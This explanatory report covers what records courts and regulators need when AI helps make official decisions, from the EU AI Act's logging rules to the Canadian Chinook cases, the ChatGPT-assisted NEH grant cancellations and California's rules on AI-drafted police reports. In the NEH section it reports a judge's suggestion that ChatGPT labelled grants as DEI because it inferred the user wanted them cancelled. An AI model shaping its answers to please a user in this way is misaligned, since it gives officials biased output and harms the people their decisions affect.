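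appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the minimum log for those systems: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, wrongly gives this list as the minimum for every high-risk system. A benefits agency that followed it would look for a reference database it does not have, and might still not save its summaries.

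*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is a fair account of how such decisions go wrong, but an ambitious reading of the law, since Article 12 refers to how the system functions and does not mention the reasoning of the person using it.

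Articles 19 and 26(6) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An agency that rents a hosted model may control only part of the log, so a reviewer may need records from both the agency and the provider.

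Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products on sale, full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system. Where appropriate, they can have remote access through technical interfaces. They can see source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess conformity and other checks have failed or were insufficient. Article 21 requires providers to hand over the logs they control on a reasoned request.

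*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, strengthens the powers of the European Commission's AI Office. The Office now supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. They can order a company to preserve data and explain its system, and can fine it for false, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision faces periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

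The AI Office has five years from an infringement to act, but a company may be entitled to delete its logs after six months. An order to preserve data helps only if the data still exists when the order arrives. An appeal against a benefits refusal could also easily outlast the logs.

The amending law also postponed these duties, because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

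| Systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities and already in use when the rules start | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

If the disability agency were in the EU and already using its summarising tool, it could have until August 2030 to comply. Its supplier might also argue that the tool is not high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. The supplier would have to document that argument, but the exemption could remove the duty to log the summarising step, which a reviewer would need in order to know what the official read.

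The three regimes differ most in what they do about later changes:

| | US medicines (Part 11) | Financial audit (AS 1215, ISA 230) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record must show | Who created, changed or deleted an entry, and when | The work, results and conclusions, and who did and reviewed the work | Events relevant to risk and monitoring |
| Minimum retention | As long as the underlying record | Seven years (AS 1215), ordinarily five (ISA 230) | Six months |
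| Later changes | Earlier entries must stay readable | Additions need a date, name and reason, and deletions are forbidden | Article 12 has no rule |

### The draft logging standards

Two technical standards will specify some of the details that Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026, prEN 18229-1) builds on it for the AI Act. If the EU cites the finished European standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that systems following that standard meet the legal requirements it covers.

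The international draft makes the choice of which events to log depend on risk. The technical documentation has to justify the criteria for logging an event, explain how accurate the timestamps are, and specify what happens when the log's memory fills up. These requirements help a hostile reviewer. If the provider wrote down in advance that the system logs every summary, it has to explain a missing one and can't reply that it never meant to log it.

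The European draft counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so a provider could log that an official never opened the medical file. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could be much longer than six months.

The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An inspector checking a product needs that, but a claimant needs to know what happened to her own file. A log could meet the definition by showing that the approved summariser ran normally at 10:02, without preserving the summary. The Act doesn't cover the British condition-matching tool, whose logs normally omit what it returned,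 but a similar tool in an EU country might meet the definition.

When *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described the two standards on 5 June, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The German standards body's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), refers to the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin.

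### Whether Article 12 requires tamper-evident logs

Companies that sell logging software often present tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes to their entries, as a requirement of Article 12. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* shows how a buyer might get that impression. The page gives a reasonable summary of the Article that does not mention tampering, then presents the product's "immutable audit traces", with signatures and hash chains (which link each entry to the one before it), as a way to meet the Article.

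Article 12 does not require logs to be protected against alteration, and none of its three paragraphs mentions hashes or signatures. Article 19 requires providers to keep their logs, so deleting them early is a breach, but it does not prescribe how to prove that nobody edited them. The Act's cybersecurity rules, in Article 15, address attacks by unauthorised outsiders, whereas a reviewer who distrusts the agency worries about the agency's own staff.

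A better argument for the vendors' position is that a log its owner can quietly rewrite is a poor tool for identifying risks, and an authority could reasonably ask how a provider knows that its logs are accurate. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 also supports this position, since it requires organisations to identify their integrity requirements and protect the information. But it mentions checks for tampering only in a list of things that logging "can include". The European draft has a clause on log protection, and the final version could bring good practice closer to an obligation for companies that rely on the standard.

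Tamper evidence is worth buying, although Article 12 does not currently require it. Part 11 comes closer to requiring it, because earlier entries must be preserved when a record is changed, but it does not require hash chains either. Buyers should also check what a seller means by "integrity". The European draft defines it as both accuracy and completeness, and a hash chain establishes neither.

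## Appeal and judicial review: checking a decision on the record made at the time

An appeal court usually judges a decision only on the material the body below sends it, whereas an inspector can search a factory's own systems and follow up any leads from a photograph. If the benefits agency's log sits on a supplier's server and nobody puts it before the judges, it usually can't affect the appeal.

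### What the court reads

In an appeal from a trial court, the record consists mainly of the papers and exhibits that the parties filed and a transcript of the hearing. When a court reviews a government agency's decision, the agency assembles the record. US federal courts review "the whole record". *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), a New York federal court ruling, defines this as everything the agency's decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered". Canada's immigration department must produce all the relevant documents it holds in a bundle called the certified tribunal record.

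English courts rely more on the public body's honesty. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, explains that judicial review normally involves no oral evidence and no order to hand over documents. Instead, a duty of candour requires the public body to explain all the relevant facts, including those that damage its case. If the claimant argued that nobody had considered her specialist's letter, the benefits agency would have to tell the court about the summarising tool.

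Courts admit little evidence from outside the record. *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, a Canadian judgment (Battista, 2024), lists the main exceptions: general background that helps the court understand the case, evidence of a defect in the procedure, and evidence that the decision-maker had no basis for a finding. A log showing that the model never received page 112 of the medical file could qualify as evidence of a procedural defect. A general article about errors in AI summaries would be harder to admit.

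### How closely the court looks

Under the *correctness* standard, the court answers the question itself and replaces the decision-maker's answer if it disagrees. *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (Brown, 2023) applies this standard to procedural fairness, such as whether an applicant should have had a chance to respond to the officer's concerns.

Under *reasonableness*, the court asks whether the reasoning is coherent and fits the facts and the law. It does not reweigh the evidence, and the challenger has to show a serious flaw. US appeal courts apply a third standard, *clear error*, to a trial judge's findings of fact. They overturn a finding only if the whole record leaves them firmly convinced the judge made a mistake.

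Under these standards, the benefits claimant would do badly to argue that the official gave the specialist's letter too little weight, because she would be asking the court to weigh the evidence again. She would do better to argue that the official never considered the letter, since ignoring relevant evidence is a legal error. The most useful item in the decision record is therefore the text the official had in front of her when she decided.

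Under the *harmless error* rule, a court leaves a decision in place if a proven error made no difference. In US administrative cases, the challenger usually has to show harm, and an English court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same. The agency might argue that the specialist's letter only repeated a diagnosis already in the summary. A court can test that argument by comparing the two documents, so the saved summary could help either side.

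### Reasons given at the time

The US rule that courts judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1943. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It based its order on principles from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the order, and refused to uphold it on a different ground that the SEC argued in court. The SEC then reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

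*DHS v. Regents* (2020) applied the rule to a much larger decision. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended a programme that protected people from deportation if they had come to the United States as children. After a judge gave the department time to explain the decision better, a new secretary issued a memo in 2018 with additional reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider them. The department could have expanded on its original reasons or made a fresh decision, but it could not defend the 2017 decision on grounds it had not given at the time.

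Suppose that during an appeal, the benefits agency prompts its model to explain why the summary left out the specialist's letter, and gets the answer that the letter was out of date. A court applying *Chenery* would not accept this after-the-fact explanation as a ground for the refusal. The court would be more likely to accept an explanation the model generated before the refusal, but only if the official had read and adopted it. Otherwise, the timestamp shows only that the text existed when she decided, not that it gives her reasons.

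English courts are less strict. According to Sales, a body that had to give reasons at the time ordinarily cannot change or add to them later, particularly without a supporting record from the time. If it gave no reasons, courts have sometimes accepted an explanation in later correspondence. Sales suggests that courts should be more open to later explanations for automated systems, because giving reasons immediately may slow those systems down, but should be careful when the responsible official cannot explain the result.

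This seems too generous to the agency. A system that cannot produce reasons immediately can still save its input, output and model version with almost no delay. An agency that saved none of these should have more trouble persuading a court to accept a later explanation.

### The Canadian Chinook cases

Canada's Federal Court has dealt with software in official decisions more often than most courts because of Chinook, the spreadsheet-based tool that came up in the Quebec arbitration case. The immigration department developed Chinook in 2018 to handle growing numbers of temporary visa applications. It displays information from the department's main case system in columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal that an officer can adapt. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, says Chinook probably should not be called AI, and the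 International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* suggests calling it "Automated Decision Support" instead.

In *Haghshenas*, an Iranian businessman wanted a work permit to start a company installing lifts and escalators. An officer refused, partly because the business plan forecast profits of more than C$540,000 in the first year without evidence of any clients. The applicant argued that AI had produced the refusal. Justice Brown accepted that AI had "assembled" some of the input, but found on the evidence that an officer had made the decision. He dismissed the case, holding that the use of AI had no bearing on whether the decision was reasonable and that to find otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

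In *Pjetracaj c. Canada (Citoyenneté et Immigration)* (Go, 2025), the applicant was an Albanian man who wanted to visit his son. The officer doubted his finances, noting a deposit of US$10,000 the day before the bank statement was issued. The applicant argued that the officer had let Chinook make the decision, and relied on a few pages of an article by government lawyers and analysts. Justice Go refused to admit the article, which described a different pilot project, for applications from China and India, and stated that the system issued no automatic refusals. She also found no evidence that Chinook had made the decision.

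Torkin Manes' *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI*, a Canadian law firm's commentary, suggests courts may be developing a "clear evidence" standard for such challenges. It wrongly states there was no evidence the officer had used Chinook. According to Go's judgment, the officer's file notes recorded its use, but the applicant could not show that the tool had affected the result. A log entry saying only "processed with AI assistance" would leave a benefits claimant in the same position.

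### Working notes that the department deleted

Battista's judgment in *Mehrara* deals with missing records. An officer refused Fatemah Mehrara a permit to study management in Canada. Officers using Chinook can type working notes, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note". Each day the department deletes these notes and all other material that Chinook generates. Mehrara argued that the court could not review the refusal properly without the deleted material.

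The usual remedy for an incomplete record is a court order to produce the missing documents. Mehrara's lawyers had not asked for one because the material no longer existed. Battista thought they should have asked anyway, but he decided the point as if they had. He held that the record was complete because judicial review examines the reasons an officer finally gave, not the passing thoughts in working notes. He added that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to read every such note.

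Battista also refused to drop the legal presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. Mehrara's lawyers had argued that a tool that organises and summarises an application makes the officer less likely to read all of it. Battista replied that an applicant can rebut the presumption without seeing the officer's complete file, by pointing to important evidence that the reasons do not address.

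Mehrara won in that way. Her study plan explained that she needed management training to restart a business that the pandemic had halted. The officer doubted that her studies made sense but did not address this explanation, so Battista set the refusal aside and ordered a different officer to decide again. Law360 Canada reads the case as showing that help from technology does not excuse inadequate reasoning.

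The benefits claimant could use the same argument. If the refusal letter doesn't mention an important specialist's report, she may not need the agency's logs. But if the letter includes a standard sentence that the official considered all the medical evidence, and the court accepts it, she would need the summary to show that the official had not seen the report.

Battista's ruling on the deleted material also depends on what Chinook does. He found that Chinook did not rework the evidence or describe it in new terms, whereas a language model that condenses 180 pages to two does both. He limited the ruling accordingly, saying that other cases might turn out differently and that systematic daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". Deciding relevance case by case is difficult because daily deletion destroys the material before anyone knows what the applicant will argue.

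The department does keep its final decisions. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it does "not delete any of the determinations of the officers" or the reasons for them (openparliament.ca). This is consistent with *Mehrara*, because officers' final notes go into the main case system and only the working material is lost.

Canadian courts do act when documents the applicant submitted are missing from the record, because nobody can tell whether the decision-maker received them. In a citizenship case, the Federal Court of Canada set a decision aside because it could not find the missing documents elsewhere and so could not review whether the decision was lawful. A scanned medical file without page 112 would be closer to that case than to *Mehrara*.

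A more recent refusal would test the Chinook rulings, in which the applicants could not connect the software to any particular mistake. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that Canada's immigration department refused an application from Dr. Adé, a biomedical researcher, in a letter listing job duties she had never performed or described. The letter disclosed the use of generative AI and stated that an officer had verified all the generated content. Her lawyer asked how anyone could have read the description and believed it matched his client. Dr. Adé could connect the software to a specific mistake by comparing the letter with her application, and the statement about verification would then count against the department.

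Sales would make such challenges easier. If there are signs of a wider fault in an automated system, he would let courts require the public body to explain how the system works, since only that body has the information. He also suggests that the duty of candour should apply before a claim begins. Claimants in England normally have at most three months to apply, which is little time to investigate software from outside.

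### Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. McMahon's judgment of May 2026 describes how two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting unit, chose which grants to cancel.

NEH staff had already rated each grant for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants that staff had marked as having no such link. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested an answer of fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and his colleague read none of the grant applications. For a history of the plastics industry's influence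 on building codes, ChatGPT answered yes, summarised the project and added "#DEI".

None of this was in the 27 documents that the government first gave the court as the record. They did not say who had chosen the grants or how, or mention ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete, ordered the government to add to it and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence. The government produced about 3,700 more documents. McMahon found that it had not searched for them in good faith and had wrongly told the court that the original record was complete.

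The new evidence also showed that the signature on the cancellation letters meant little. The letters bore the name of Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, but he had not typed it on them and did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He had asked DOGE to spare grants with no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". DOGE rejected his recommendation.

The missing documents changed the case. Before they emerged, McMahon held that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE acted without legal authority. In May 2026 she ruled for them on that claim and found violations of free speech and equal protection. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that she permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations. A tamper-evident log of the original 27 documents could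 have passed every check without showing who made the decision.

When the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's output, McMahon answered that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). She also found "not a scintilla of evidence" of meaningful review before DOGE acted on the classifications (quoted by the law firm Sidley, 2026). She did not hold that officials may never use ChatGPT.

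She also suggested that ChatGPT might have given Fox reasons to cancel grants because it inferred that he wanted them. Some of the answers fit that explanation, but a badly worded question could also have produced them, and her judgment does not depend on which is right. The saved prompt was better evidence than any theory of the model's behaviour because it showed what Fox had asked and what he had left undefined.

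### European rulings on disclosing how a system works

A person can also be unable to challenge a decision because nobody has explained the system behind it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that information must include.

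It held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The company might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

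The explanation has to describe what the company really did in her case, so the company needs a reliable record of it. But the right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and the benefits agency would argue that an official made its decision. That argument may fail if the official relied heavily on the system, because the same court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

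The Dutch Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, imposed a broader duty in May 2017. The case concerned AERIUS, software that officials relied on when granting permits to calculate how much nitrogen a farm or other project would deposit on protected nature areas. The court warned that opponents of a permit could face a "black box" whose results they had no way to check. It required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software in full and in good time, without waiting for a request.

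An opponent with that information can repeat a nitrogen calculation and dispute a particular assumption, but a language model has no comparable list of assumptions. For the summarising tool, the nearest equivalent would be the prompt, the exact model version and the results of tests against full medical files. These would reveal an instruction to keep every summary to two pages, but the claimant would still need the summary of her own file to check whether it omitted the specialist's letter.

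### Appeals against court decisions written with AI

Judges do not normally put their drafts or prompts into the record, so the text of the judgment may be an appeal court's only evidence that a judge used AI. In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a criminal conviction because the trial judge had left a chatbot's message in the written judgment. The message introduced a rewritten section that was ready to copy and paste. The court also annulled the trial and ordered a new one before a different judge.

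In *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided in June 2025, the Court of Appeals of Georgia, in the United States, set aside a trial judge's order refusing to reopen a divorce because the order relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, and his brief on appeal contained more false citations. The appeal court returned the case to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected generative AI but did not need to prove who or what had invented the cases.

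The Georgia ruling is easier for other courts to follow because any judge can look up a citation. The Esquel court relied on a slip that a more careful judge would have deleted, though deleting it would not have changed how much of the reasoning was the judge's own. Administrative Law Matters describes the annulled Quebec award as a basic case of a decision-maker delegating a task he had to perform himself. A court that suspects this but finds no leftover message or invented case has only circumstantial evidence, as LaPaglia did in his challenge to the Valve award.

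### The three kinds of review compared

A missing log entry can matter much more to one reviewer than to another. On appeal, its effect depends on whether the court can still judge the decision from the reasons and the remaining documents.

| | Enforcement review | Regulatory inspection | Appellate review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A party to the arbitration | The authority, with or without a complaint | A losing party or someone the decision affects |
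| What the reviewer may examine | The award, the arbitration agreement and evidence of a listed fault | Records, systems and sometimes premises and staff, within the authority's legal powers | Mainly the record from the original proceeding and the reasons given |
| Who bears the burden | The party challenging the award, though the court may raise public policy itself | The organisation has to produce the records the law requires | Usually the challenger |
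| What a gap in the record leads to | Usually nothing, unless other evidence points to a fault | A finding of non-compliance if the law required the record | An order for more documents, or a new decision if the court cannot review the old one. The gap may not matter if the reasons are enough |
| Whether anyone can add to the record | The parties can file evidence, but the secrecy of deliberations may protect the arbitrator's files | Often yes, with a label showing the late date, but the addition may not cure the breach | Documents from the time can usually go in. New reasons usually cannot |
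| Remedy | The court annuls the award or refuses to enforce it | A warning, an order to correct the fault, or a fine | The court sets the decision aside and usually sends it back for a fresh one |

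## What the record of AI involvement must contain

In the humanities grants case, the judge could see exactly what Fox had asked ChatGPT because the prompt had survived. To avoid depending on luck, an organisation has to decide in advance what its AI system saves, since much of the material disappears when a session ends. A record with the right contents lets the organisation answer the first three of the tribunal's questions: what went in and came out, which system it was, and who decided on what grounds. Showing that nobody altered the record or left something out takes other safeguards.

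### The contents, item by item

The record should contain the input documents in the exact form the model received them. In many systems, other software turns scanned pages into text and may cut a long file to fit the model's limit. The agency needs to save the resulting text as well as the scan, because a page that is legible in the scan may have reached the model blank.

Most systems combine a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the agency or its supplier, with a user prompt, which contains the request in a particular case. Without the system prompt, the tribunal cannot tell whether the model left out the specialist's letter against its instructions or because of them.

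Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt. In the disability claim, these might be extracts from the agency's guidance on heart conditions. The record must contain the passages themselves, not just a link to the guidance, because the agency may revise it and the same search may return different extracts a year later. Without them, nobody can tell whether the prompt contained outdated guidance.

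A tool call is a request from the model to another program, such as a search for the claimant's earlier awards. The record must contain the request, the reply and any error message, because without them a reviewer can't tell a search that timed out from one that found nothing.

A reviewer needs the exact model version to identify the system, since suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The reviewer also needs the settings, including the output limit and temperature. The output limit stops the model after a fixed amount of text, so a low limit could have cut off the end of the summary. The agency could fix that by raising the limit, without changing the model. Temperature controls how much the output varies between runs.

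The raw output is the model's text before anyone edited it. If the agency keeps only the final version, a reviewer cannot tell whether the model never mentioned the specialist's letter or an official deleted the mention. The record should therefore hold both versions. For each fact or citation that someone checked, it should also give the source, the page, the result and the checker's name.

The policy in force includes the manual the official worked under and any threshold applied to a model's scores. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model that answers yes, no or "TBD" (to be decided), with thresholds that the operator can change without retraining it. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.78, the system acts on that answer when the threshold is 0.75, but can refer the case to a person when the threshold is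 0.80. A reviewer who has the score but not the threshold cannot tell whether the system followed its rules.

The record should name the people who ran the tool, checked its output and made the decision, so that a tribunal could question them. It should also give the time of each action to show the order in which they happened. If two systems' clocks differ by five minutes, a summary can appear to have been written after the decision it informed, so the record should also state which clock each time came from.

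### A completed record for the disability claim

With invented details, the agency's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Claim refused on 9 June 2026 at 10:40. Reason: no evidence that a heart condition limits daily activities |
| Decision-maker | Official 2291, whose name the tribunal can obtain from the staff register |
| Input documents | Scanned medical file of 180 pages, and the text extracted from it |
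| System prompt | Version 7: "Summarise the file in no more than two pages. List diagnoses, treatment and limits on daily activities." |
| User prompt | "Summarise for a new disability claim." |
| Retrieved passages | Full text of two extracts from the January 2026 medical guidance. One advises giving less weight to reports more than 12 months old |
| Tool calls | One search for earlier awards at 10:02. Reply: none found. No errors |
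| Model and settings | Supplier's model, version of 11 February 2026. Temperature 0. Output limit of about 1,500 words |
| Raw output | Full text of the summary, 870 words, returned at 10:03 |
| Human edits | Official 2291 corrected a drug dose at 10:19. Both versions kept |
| Checks | Official 2291 compared the diagnoses and drugs with the family doctor's report (pages 14 to 16) at 10:21. No other checks recorded |
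| Policy in force | Decision manual 4.2: officials may rely on the summary unless it is unclear |
| Approvals | On 2 March 2026 the head of operations approved the tool for files of up to 100 pages, and waived that limit until 31 May |
| Clock | All times from the agency's central time server |

### Reading back from the refusal

A tribunal judge who has never seen the tool can start with the reason for the refusal. The agency found no evidence that a heart condition limited the claimant's activities. But on page 112 of the claimant's file is a letter in which a specialist wrote that she cannot climb a flight of stairs. The judge opens the summary and finds no mention of the letter. The official changed only a drug dose in the summary, so the letter was already missing from the model's output.

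The judge then finds the whole letter on page 112 of the extracted text, so the scanner did not lose it. The summary is 870 words, well below the output limit, so that setting did not cut it short. The instruction to keep to two pages may have led the model to omit the letter, or the guidance on older reports may have, since the letter was 14 months old. The judge cannot tell from the record which it was, but can still decide the appeal, because the letter reached the model and was missing from the summary that the official was allowed to rely on.

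The approvals show that the waiver for long files ended on 31 May. Nine days later, the agency used the tool on a 180-page file, a problem the claimant's lawyer could hardly have guessed. The judge still does not know whether the official opened page 112 herself. The manual did not require her to, and the checks do not record that she did, but people often read things without logging it.

### Technical events, approvals and waivers

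The judge found the expired waiver because the agency had stored it with the technical details. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that organisations often scatter such information across development tools, configuration files and emails. Developers' tools track versions and test results well but often omit who approved a change and why.

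Ojewale and colleagues propose one chronological log for both. Software automatically records technical events, such as a training run, a test result, the release of a new version or a change to a prompt template. People add three kinds of entry:

- an approval, for example to release a version
- a risk waiver, which permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose
- an attestation, for example that testing is complete

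Each of these names the person responsible and gives the reasons, the scope, any conditions and the supporting documents. All entries use the same identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment (one installation of the system), so a reviewer can trace a deployment in date order and see which version passed its tests, which went live and who authorised it. A regulator or industry body could add rules to the format, such as requiring an approval before any release. If an outside supplier will not share its logs, it can give the agency a signed reference to an entry, along with a few harmless details, and an auditor can check the link later.

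They also built a small open-source version, which suggests that such a log is practical, but they have not tested whether auditors or regulators can use it. They acknowledge that a log can establish the order of events but not what caused them, which is why the judge could not tell whether the page limit or the guidance had kept the letter out.

This design suits an inspector better than a claimant. The shared fields identify the model and the deployment but not the individual case, so the benefits agency would have to put the claim number in a free-form field. Each time someone uses the model, the demonstration software logs hashes of the request and the response, with an optional short preview. Ojewale and colleagues prefer "metadata over raw text" for privacy reasons, and suggest that the record point to fuller logs with stricter access. If the agency did not keep them, the judge could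 trace the waiver but not read the summary.

### The proposed Agent Audit Trail format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for AI agents that leaves out the text entirely. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF lists the first version, from March 2026, as an individual's draft with no IETF group backing it. A second version followed in August.

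Every record has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and software version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. A field added in August shows whether the system wrote the record before, during or after the action. If a policy check blocks an agent's decision, the system must log the block before the action would have taken place, because a later entry cannot prove that the check came first.

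The draft makes several fields optional that an outside reviewer would consider essential. One is the model's identifier, so a log can follow the format without identifying the model. Another records a human who intervenes or overrides the agent, and the draft recommends identifying that person by a pseudonym or role. There is no equivalent field for someone who accepts the agent's output, as the benefits official did.

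The records must not contain raw inputs or outputs. They contain hashes instead, though these are optional for most actions. An organisation may keep the text in a separate system, linked by record number, but the format does not require this.

In Sharif's worked example, an agent runs a sanctions check, approves a £500 payment and sends it in 1.2 seconds. Six records give the times, the model, the policy applied and a confidence score of 0.97. The agent's reasoning and the payment instructions appear only as hashes, so a reviewer could not tell from the log who received the money or why.

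The draft is also unreliable on the EU AI Act. Like BAUER GROUP's notes, it applies the biometric logging list too widely, and it gives the old start date of August 2026.

### What a hash cannot replace

A hash can identify a document only if someone still has a copy, because no one can recover the text from the hash.

Recreating a lost document can fail too. Suppose the agency saved only the hash of the extracted text, but still has the scan. For the appeal, it extracts the text again with software that the supplier has since updated. The new version reads one smudged letter differently, so the hashes do not match. The judge knows that the two texts differ, but cannot tell whether the difference is one letter or all of page 112.

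Hashing also does little to hide short or predictable entries. The Department for Work and Pensions' tool returns a medical condition from an official list. If the department logged a plain hash of each result, anyone with the list could hash every condition on it and find the match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but the department would then have to keep that value safe.

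Hashes are more useful when an organisation has to delete personal data. Sharif's format replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone", which keeps its time, the reason for deletion and the original record's hash. The tombstone can also keep a hash of the full content, which would let a reviewer recognise another copy, but the reviewer cannot read the deleted content from the tombstone alone.

### California's law on AI-written police reports

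California's SB 524 requires police to keep the text itself when they use AI to draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, and AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces the enacted text. Each report must name the AI program and disclose that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are correct.

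The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings, if any, went into the report. The law does not require it to keep the prompt or the model version.

Draft One, an AI report-writing tool from the body-camera maker Axon, used to save no copy of the AI's original draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation of the tool in July 2025. An Axon product manager had said publicly that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for customers. The tool worked only from the recording's audio. If a report described a "threatening gesture", nobody could tell afterwards,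 without the original draft, whether the officer had seen one or the AI had assumed it.

Axon's logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but contained none of the draft's text. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Axon's tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 such reports because it required a disclosure line in each one and could search for it.

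The product has evidently changed since then. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists a retention report for original AI drafts. But it also describes how an officer can ask for a shorter or longer version, add details, or discard the draft. If the officer uses the third version, California law still requires the agency to keep only the first. A defence lawyer who compared that first draft with the signed report could not separate the AI's revisions from the officer's.

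Officers can also type or dictate extra facts before the tool writes anything. Axon does not store these notes, and its audit trail shows only that the officer provided some. An officer can also generate a report from notes alone, which leaves no recording for the audit trail to identify.

Earlier versions of the bill contained two provisions that would have helped the defence lawyer, but lawmakers removed both. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required the audit trail to name anyone who changed a report. The March 2025 version would have required agencies to keep every draft.

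### The Kerala High Court's policy

In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy for judges and staff in the state's district courts. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reproduces its ten guidelines. Judges may not use AI to reach findings or judgments, and may use only approved tools for other work. Courts must keep "a detailed audit of all instances" in which they use AI, recording the tools and "the human verification process adopted". The policy is mandatory, and a breach can lead to disciplinary action, according to the Universidad de los Andes catalogue entry *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*.

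Kerala's rule covers the step that the Quebec arbitrator skipped. If a clerk uses an approved tool to translate a contract, a judge or a qualified translator must verify the result, and the court must record how they verified it. A litigant who disputes the translation could then challenge the recorded method. California requires only the officer's signature, which does not show how the officer checked the report.

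However, the guidelines do not require courts to keep the prompt, the input or the output, so a reviewer could have a full description of the check but no copy of the checked text. The guidelines also set no retention period and give the parties no right to see the record. A court that combined Kerala's entry on verification with California's saved draft would have a much better record than either rule requires.

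### Storage, privacy and the reviewer's time

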